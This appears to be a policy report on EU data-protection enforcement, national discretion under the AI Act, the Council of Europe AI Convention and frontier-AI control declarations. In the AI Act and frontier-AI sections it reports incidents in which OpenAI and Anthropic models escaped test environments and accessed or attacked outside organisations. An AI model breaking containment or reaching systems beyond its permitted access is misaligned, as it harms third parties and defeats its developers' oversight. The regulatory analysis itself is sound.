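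The lead authority has 15 months from confirming its role to submit a draft decision, and can extend this once, by up to 12 months, in exceptionally complex cases. Simple cases have a limit of 12 months. If Ireland's authority received another complaint like those against Google's location tracking, it would have to send the other authorities a draft within 27 months of confirming its role. The final decision could take longer, particularly if other authorities objected.

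A missed deadline has limited consequences. Under Article 14, a late step and the final decision remain legally valid. This protects complainants from a company that tries to overturn a fine only because it came late, but it also means that the lead authority loses no powers by being slow. A complainant who sues an authority for inaction can still cite the missed deadline. If the lead authority extends its deadline and then misses it, an authority that has warned of a need to act can take temporary measures on its own territory without having to prove urgency.

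EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the regulation's deadlines and the duty to decide every case in *A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), but objects that lead authorities, "normally Ireland", keep disproportionate discretion. It had asked for a joint case file open to everyone involved. Under the final text, authorities share a cooperation file that complainants and companies cannot see. Complainants can read the separate administrative file only in some circumstances. EDRi also fears that authorities will settle complaints early with companies, although the regulation lets a complainant object before that happens.

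The new rules would probably have made the most difference in cases like Google's, where the problem was delay. They do less about the low fines in Irish draft decisions, which the Board could already correct, and nothing to speed up the Irish courts, where most of the €4.5 billion is still pending.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the GDPR itself, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same information about a person could count as personal for one company but not another. It would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. These changes would apply to all member states and leave the lead authorities in place.

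On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a way to streamline the rules. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they refused to change the definition of personal data, a change that the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor had also opposed. Rudl (2026) adds in the German news report *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", but people would have a right to object. The Council also wants the Board to give technical and legal advice so that authorities treat pseudonymised data alike. This would address businesses' main complaint, that authorities interpret the same words differently.

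On other points the Council defended national arrangements. The Commission had proposed a single EU portal where companies would report cybersecurity incidents, but the member states preferred national portals. They also rejected a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once, in their browser, and chose to keep the existing ePrivacy rules with more exceptions. If the final law keeps that position, France and other countries can presumably go on enforcing cookie rules without waiting for a lead authority.

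Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, criticises the position as a retreat from simplification. By contrast, a trade union institute's study, which netzpolitik.org lists under *Digitaler Omnibus*, finds that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

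None of this was law by early December 2026. The European Parliament still had to agree on its position before it could begin negotiating a final text with the Council. Rudl expected that position in February 2027. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site.

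## The EU AI Act: what member states may decide and what they may not

While the GDPR amendments waited for the European Parliament, a companion proposal on artificial intelligence became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. It amends the AI Act of 2024, which, like the GDPR, applies directly in every member state. The AI Act leaves governments considerable choice about some uses of AI, especially by the police and the armed forces, but almost none about the most capable models, for which only the European Commission enforces the rules.

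### The national choices

| Subject | What a member state may do | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police | Permit it by law in three situations | Looser |
| Facial recognition in general | Restrict it further or ban it | Stricter |
| Military, defence and national security | Use AI outside the Act | Exempt |
| Workers | Protect them better when employers use AI | Stricter |
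| Penalties for most breaches | Set them within EU limits | Either |
| National authorities | Choose, staff and fund them | Either |
| General-purpose AI models | Almost nothing | – |

The broadest exemption covers AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. If an intelligence agency and an ordinary police force share a facial recognition tool, the Act still applies to the police's use of it.

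Governments largely decide for themselves what counts as national security, although the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The military exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so a company that sells a model to the public cannot avoid the rules on that model by also supplying it to an army.

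The clause on workers resembles the GDPR's clause on employment, but it lets national laws and collective agreements depart from the Act only to give workers more protection.

Member states have more freedom to be lenient on penalties. Each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so a police force that misuses facial recognition could be fined in one country but not in another.

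### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition, and other remote biometric identification, in public places. A member state can pass a law that permits it in three situations:

- searching for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
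- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

Police who rely on this derogation must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete everything they have collected.

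Because of the four-year threshold, national criminal law also affects police powers. If the same offence carries a maximum sentence of five years in one country and three in another, only police in the first can use live facial recognition to find a suspect.

The arrangement was a compromise. A cross-party majority in the European Parliament had voted for a total ban, while national governments wanted exceptions for the police, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Parliament still obtained a strict default, under which a country that passes no law keeps the ban. By contrast, every country could use the Montreal Protocol's quarantine exemption without asking for permission.

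Sweden has used the option. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that parliament approved a law allowing police to use the technology in cases involving kidnapping, human trafficking, serious crime and threats to life, and that the government expected the law to take effect on 1 July 2026.

Germany came close that summer to letting its federal police use live facial recognition when there is urgent danger to the state or to a person. The Bundestag voted for the bill, but too few members were present to make the vote final. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* reports that the bill had to wait until after the summer recess at the earliest, and then needed approval from the Federal Council, which represents the German states.

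Denmark and Ireland have older opt-outs under the EU treaties. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists three police-related bans that are based on the EU's data protection powers. They cover remote biometric identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. Most of the rest of the Act is based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market.

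Denmark stays out of most EU law on policing and justice, so these limits on police use do not bind it. Ireland is exempt from them only where it has not joined the underlying EU rules on police and judicial cooperation. Neither opt-out helps technology companies, because the rules on their products and models apply in both countries as they do elsewhere in the EU.

### Who bears the cost

Other governments lose little when Sweden permits live facial recognition, and in this respect the choice resembles a reservation to a human rights treaty. Police forces do not move to countries with looser rules, and Austria can still keep its ban.

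Some effects cross borders. Cameras in Malmö scan Danish commuters as well as Swedes, and a company that sells these systems has to follow different rules in different countries. A lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* expects "some fragmentation" for this reason. But these effects are small compared with the billions of dollars of Chinese orders at stake in the dispute over chip-making machines.

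The civil liberties objection is that the people being filmed are harmed most, whatever happens to other governments. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician and former member of the European Parliament, points out that more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for crimes on the Act's list. He argues that police could use these warrants to justify permanent live surveillance of any public space in Europe.

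That would be hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which requires each use to be approved and limited in time, place and person. But a camera has to scan everyone who passes to find one suspect, so even a properly approved search affects thousands of people who aren't suspects. Much also depends on how demanding the courts are, which varies between countries.

Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog add that the Act allows police to identify people they have "targeted", a vague word that could cover people who are not formal suspects. They also found that many member states, including Italy and the Netherlands, had not passed specific laws on how police may handle biometric data.

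EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that member states should use the same discretion to pass stricter laws. A member state can ban live identification completely and extend the ban to private companies. Police who want to identify people afterwards from recordings also need a national law that meets the Act's conditions. Campaigners can therefore seek stricter rules in one country without persuading the other 26, though that country may refuse.

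### Late authorities and later deadlines

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Germany was among those that missed the deadline. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still reminded governments to designate these authorities properly and give them enough resources.

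The preamble to the European Union regulation of July 2026 gives two main reasons for postponing the rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. National authorities were set up late, and technical standards were also late.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
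| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The postponement applies in every member state, including those that had their authorities ready. Governments that missed a deadline therefore helped to relax the rule for everyone, which no national opt-out could have done. The missing standards also contributed, because companies would have struggled to comply without them even if every government had been on time.

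The Omnibus also gave member states a small choice. The new ban on AI that makes child abuse material does not apply where national law recognises a defence, such as for police investigations or testing a system's safeguards.

### One enforcer for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Every company that puts one on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies with the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for instance from cyberattacks, biological weapons or AI acting outside human control. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives the threshold for these extra duties as more than 10^25 calculations used in training.

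These duties depend on where a company sells, so it gains nothing by moving from Dublin to Luxembourg, or even to California, as long as it keeps selling in the EU. It also can't choose its enforcer, which the GDPR's one-stop-shop often allows, because the Commission's AI Office handles every case.

The Omnibus widened the AI Office's role to include supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or one from the same corporate group, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would deal with a breach of the transparency rules by OpenAI's own chatbot, while the Spanish authority would normally be responsible for a chatbot that a Spanish bank built on OpenAI's model. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why.

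The legislators gave practical reasons. In the preamble to the 2024 Act, they referred to making the best use of expertise at EU level. In the preamble to the Omnibus, they referred to coherence and the wide reach of these systems, and warned against "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", which companies had complained about under the GDPR.

Neither preamble cites the GDPR's enforcement record as a reason for central enforcement. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that central enforcement avoids the fragmentation that has slowed GDPR cases, but he is describing an advantage of the design, not the legislators' reasons for choosing it. The GDPR probably influenced them, though this is an inference.

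The AI Office's staffing is another reason to centralise. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Split evenly among 27 countries, that would be fewer than three each. Even together they may be too few, since a report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has asked for 38 more across the whole Office.

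Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had these powers:

1. It can demand documents and information from a company.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

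Lawyers disagree about how strong the third power is. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, by the European Commission, lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the Office's powers. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the Office asks the company to take these steps and relies on the threat of a fine if the company refuses.

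A single enforcer also attracts all the political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". An American president who wanted to protect a company from fines would have to deal with several national authorities under the GDPR, but would have to persuade only the Commission under the AI Act's rules on models.

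### The Code of Practice: an opt-out for companies

Governments can't opt out of the rules on general-purpose models, but companies can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, a recognised way to show that they comply with those rules. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

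A company that does not sign the Code of Practice has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show by other means that it complies. Meta, which did not sign, must still document its models, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If one of its models counts as one of the most advanced, Meta must also assess and reduce that model's risks. xAI did not sign two of the chapters, but still has the legal duties they cover.

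According to Christoph, the Commission has said that it will place more trust in companies that sign the Code, while those that decline can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in greater detail. Rosendorff and Milner's model of escape clauses calls for this kind of burden on those that use them. Most of the relevant companies have signed, so Meta's example does not seem to have spread.

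However, signing a code is weak evidence of compliance. The Omnibus's preamble states that following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company meets the Act's requirements. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's admission that OpenAI, which signed the whole Code, had failed to file a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

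### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission used its new powers within a month. On 1 September it announced it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies around the world, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

Two incidents that came to light in July soon became the main test. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests to leading developers, according to an October Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring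 of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't cover what happened. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or development before that point. OpenAI has said the models in the Hugging Face incident were unreleased.

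The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether an escape counts as such testing. The Act defines this testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data. The definition fits the escape badly because OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a closed environment, even though the models attacked a real company.

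The Commission reads the Act broadly. It told Soares that companies must assess and reduce the risks of their most advanced models "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty. He thinks the EU will have to amend the Act if the exemption covers such escapes.

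The broad reading makes practical sense, because a model can do damage as soon as it exists, even if it is never sold. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is built around putting products on the market or into service, which raises hard questions about models that companies haven't released. Making a company withdraw a model from sale would also achieve little if the model was never on sale.

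This familiar weakness of rules based on place of sale is the same in all 27 member states. National discretion did not create it, and a stricter government could not remove it by taking over the Commission's powers.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic and was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would require it to argue that the research exemption does not cover that duty.

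## The Council of Europe AI Convention: choosing how to cover private companies

The AI Act imposes duties on companies directly, but the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, lets each government decide how to deal with them. The Council of Europe (2024) drew up the convention and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including all 27 EU members, but it is separate from the EU. It lets countries outside Europe join many of its treaties.

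The convention aims to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law from design to retirement. Among other things, governments that join must have measures to assess and reduce risks, and must let people complain to an authority about AI systems that violate their rights. As a framework convention, it sets broad principles and leaves the details to national law, so members would have a lot of freedom even without an opt-out.

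### What Article 3 requires

Each party must apply the convention to AI activities of its public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims for a ministry. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

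Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. If the system significantly affects human rights, a country that applies the full obligations must ensure that a rejected applicant can learn enough about the decision to contest it. A country that chose other measures might rely on its consumer law or a voluntary code for banks. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty allows "administrative and voluntary measures" and does not require new legislation.

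Other measures must still conform to the treaty's "object and purpose". This test, which in the law of reservations limits the clauses a country can exclude, here limits how little a country can do. Under the explanatory report, acknowledging a risk is not enough, so a government that declared other measures and then took none would be in breach. But the treaty sets no minimum and authorizes no court to set one. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose.

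Stoyanova's legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), finds the two options hard to tell apart. The "other measures" option seems to allow more discretion, but the explanatory report lets governments meet any of the treaty's obligations through existing laws, guidance or agreements with industry. A country's declaration of which option it has chosen is therefore a poor guide to what it will require of its companies.

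A party can also change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected countries that chose other measures to develop their approach as they regulated companies more. But a country that had promised full application could also switch to other measures without leaving the treaty. A reservation is less flexible because a state normally has to make it on joining and can later only withdraw or narrow it.

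### Security, research and federal states

The convention does not cover national defence. A party doesn't have to apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. Ordinary police work is covered unless national security is at stake. As with the AI Act, governments will largely decide for themselves when national security is at stake, but the convention has no equivalent of the EU's Court of Justice to review their decisions.

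Research and development fall outside the treaty until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception looks broader than the AI Act's exception for testing in real-world conditions, because it does not depend on what the developer meant to test. It could arguably cover a test in which a model escapes and breaks into another organisation's systems. But the EU's proposed decision on joining, reproduced by EU Monitor, would implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, so if the AI Act does not cover such escapes, another EU law would have to.

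The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states. A federal government may limit its obligations to what its constitution's division of powers allows, but it must still apply the treaty to itself and recommend the relevant provisions to its states or provinces. The United States, for example, could ratify without promising how Texas will use AI in its schools. According to the explanatory report, the reservation is meant to help as many countries as possible join.

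The ban on all other reservations resembles the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it constrains governments much less. Negotiators wrote the main exemptions into the scope of the AI treaty, so a government that does not want to regulate its companies closely, or its intelligence agencies at all, does not need a reservation.

### How companies dropped out of the drafts

The first draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities by "public or private actors", as Stoyanova shows. It also gave individuals specific rights, including a right to human review. A revised draft from February 2023 was largely similar. In July 2023 a new draft removed the direct regulation of companies and the specific rights, and negotiators restored neither in the final text of March 2024. Stoyanova concludes that the concrete level of protection fell.

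Governments kept their positions confidential, and the Council of Europe told Stoyanova that it would not release them. Outsiders know about them mainly from leaks and interviews. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a report from the think tank Global Public Policy Institute, draws on seven interviews, including ones with a government negotiator, a European Commission official and a civil society representative.

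According to Hoxtell, the negotiators debated whether the treaty should cover companies only if a government chose to include them (an opt-in) or unless a government exempted them (an opt-out). The United States insisted that it could sign only with an opt-in, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. American negotiators had little authority to make promises about companies because Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies.

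The European Commission wanted an opt-out and argued that excluding companies would undermine the treaty. But it would lose little by giving way, because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless. Many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, also cared more about attracting members to the treaty than about making it strict.

Civil society groups objected that most of the risks come from how private companies design and use AI. They could comment on drafts and speak at plenary meetings, but governments excluded them from the group that wrote the text. Companies had much less to worry about, and far fewer of their representatives attended after the July 2023 draft came out.

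The United States was unwilling to bind companies but wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that a country such as China could not join while exempting its security services. EU governments refused because they regard national security as a matter for each state. The Commission was willing to bind companies but had no mandate to negotiate on national security. The compromise gave the United States an exemption for companies and the EU an exemption for national security.

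Hoxtell describes the outcome on companies as a victory for the opt-in and sometimes writes as though the treaty excluded the private sector. This slightly overstates the result, because the final text requires every party to address the risks from companies and report on how it does so, whereas a government that did nothing under a pure opt-in would have no obligations regarding companies. The Commission also won a requirement that each party declare its choice, which at least puts the decision on record.

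### Who has signed and who has ratified

The Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026.

| Date of signature | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, EU, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom, United States |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro |
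| 11 February 2025 | Canada, Japan |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania |

Only the EU had ratified the convention; the United States and the United Kingdom had not. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had earlier consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

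As of December 2026, the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 February 2027.

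Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies:

- The EU "will apply the principles and obligations" of the treaty's main chapters to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this through the AI Act, though other EU laws may contribute.
- Norway will also apply the principles and obligations to companies, but its declaration does not name a law.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and does not specify any.

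The other 18, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, made no declaration when they signed but can still make one when they ratify. None of the federal states among them has used the federal reservation so far.

The EU's declaration is the most specific, but it relies on the AI Act, which the EU can change. Two months after ratifying the treaty, the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It did not have to amend the declaration, because the declaration refers to the Act without promising any particular rule or date. If the EU weakened the Act, it would still have to meet the treaty's general obligations, but other parties would find a breach harder to prove.

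The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, had urged all member states to recognise, when ratifying the treaty, that it applies fully to private companies, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*. Norway's declaration meets that request, but Ukraine's does not.

### Did the choice buy participation?

Letting countries choose how to cover private companies was a concession meant mainly for the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. All four have signed the treaty, but none has ratified it yet, so none is bound by it.

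Countries that did not need the concession have not ratified either, so the lack of ratifications does not show that it failed. Norway agreed on the first day to apply the convention fully to private companies, but it had still not ratified two years later. Its delay is therefore not due to a refusal to cover companies, and delays elsewhere may also have little to do with Article 3.

For the United States, the change of president matters more. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under Donald Trump. The concession was probably necessary to get the American signature, although negotiators have an interest in exaggerating what they cannot accept. But it could not guarantee that the next administration would want the treaty. Trump's return did not deter Canada and Japan, which signed three weeks after he took office.

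The flexible text also failed to attract many of the countries outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate it. Six of the eleven had not signed by October 2026: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

The concession made little difference in the EU, because the AI Act applies to companies anyway. American companies would also have been outside a stricter treaty if the United States had refused to join it. The concession weakens protection most in countries that would have accepted direct rules on companies but can now choose something weaker. Negotiators offered the choice to every party, not just the four governments that wanted it most. So far, only Ukraine has declared that it will use other measures, and it is unknown whether it would have joined a stricter treaty.

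Gilligan's model of the trade-off between depth and participation helps explain the difficulty. In that model, a reluctant country gets a softer limit but still makes a definite cut. The convention's option of "other appropriate measures" also softens the obligation without removing it, but it has no defined minimum, so the measures could be anything from a strict national law to a voluntary code that few companies follow.

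Hoxtell thinks the flexibility should help the treaty last and attract members, but that it leaves gaps where AI most threatens people's rights. The report warns that the treaty could end up purely European unless major countries elsewhere ratify it. Stoyanova is more positive about the obligations themselves and argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. The treaty ties them to human rights law, which already requires governments to protect people from some harms by private companies. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties, so it could use this one to interpret existing rights. That might strengthen protection even in a European country that had chosen other measures, but it would not help people in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

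### What nobody can know yet

Compliance cannot be measured until the treaty takes effect. Each party must then report within two years on what it has done about both public authorities and companies, so the first reports may not arrive until 2029. It is also too early to look for regulatory arbitrage, because a company has no reason to move away from obligations that do not yet apply.

Even the reports may contain little information, because the parties will decide on their format and the duty to report does not extend to national security. A government that chose other measures could list voluntary codes without showing that companies follow them. The Conference of the Parties, where members will meet to review the treaty, can examine the effects of declarations and make recommendations, but it cannot impose penalties. Each country must also have an independent body to oversee compliance,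 though this can be an existing one.

Hoxtell expects the first countries to ratify to set the standard for how much governments disclose. Detailed reports would make it easier to assess each government's choice of how to cover private companies, but they could discourage other governments from joining.

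## Frontier AI agreements: what present texts leave to each country

While the Council of Europe's convention is still being ratified, governments and companies have been signing shorter statements about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). None of these statements is a treaty, so they create no legal obligations for a country to opt out of. A country's freedom comes from the wording, and above all from who sets the standard and who decides whether it has been met.

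### Seoul and the Call for Control

Companies made the first promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company set the level for itself, so two companies could both keep the promise while one accepted ten times as much risk as the other.

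Governments became more active after the test escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. In September, Norway and Finland led a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list of signatories, dated 21 September, had leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

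The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

The Call addresses its request for mandatory testing to companies, but only a government can make testing mandatory. The signatories do not promise to pass a law, and the text does not set a deadline or define a frontier model. A government could sign and then do nothing without contradicting the text. Eight of the first 20 signatory countries are EU members, where the AI Act already requires companies to assess their most advanced models, so the Call changes least for them.

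### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 has firmer wording and fewer signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not, and neither did any Chinese company. Fifteen of the 20 countries first listed on the Call, including Germany and Spain, did not sign either.

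The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which also oversee compliance. This gives each country almost complete discretion. If a country's authority has set no standard, its companies have nothing to comply with. If it recognises a company's own safety framework as the standard, the company complies by following its own rules.

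The declaration also does not settle which authority is competent. If a company based in California trained a model in Norway and sold it in Japan, it would be unclear which of the three countries' standards applied. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, has not signed, so it has made no commitment to set or recognise standards. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but it is not a national authority and has not signed either. France, Finland and the Netherlands could presumably recognise the AI Act's rules as their standard.

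Qualifying phrases can weaken a commitment to outside evaluation. One passage commits everyone to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Under a later passage, developers should support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that continuing without such tests is consistent with its existing practices.

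Some of the commitments are more definite. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage that the AI Act may not cover. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. They only recognise the value of improving how they report incidents to each other and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

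The declaration is a diplomatic statement and not a treaty, so it doesn't need a military exemption, a rule on reservations or an exit clause, and it has none of them. A government that dislikes a passage can ignore it, though with some embarrassment.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

Members of the G20, a group of large economies, disagree about how to govern AI. The United States held the group's presidency in 2026. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before a ministers' meeting in North Carolina in early September, a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

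The principles that G20 ministers issued that month are not binding, since the G20 cannot compel its members, and each government decides what following them involves. They may still have some influence because, as Stan points out, national governments cite the G20's language when they act at home. Governments could use that language to justify regulating or to excuse not doing so.

Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

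- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These describe results without specifying how to measure them or who would choose the experts. Details may follow, because Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. For now, the compact is a proposal that Burnham is asking other governments to support (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

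Britain also intends to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This weakens its position in one way, since it will be asking others to accept standards that no British statute requires. But because it has no AI law to repeal or domestic standard to defend, it can more easily accept what other countries want.

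### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States opposes global rules on AI, while China's leaders speak in favour of them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Donald Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology has harmful elements. President Xi Jinping had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. However, China did not sign the Call for Control, even though the Call's demand that AI remain under human control closely matches Xi's words, so speeches supporting international rules are weak evidence of which rules a government would accept.

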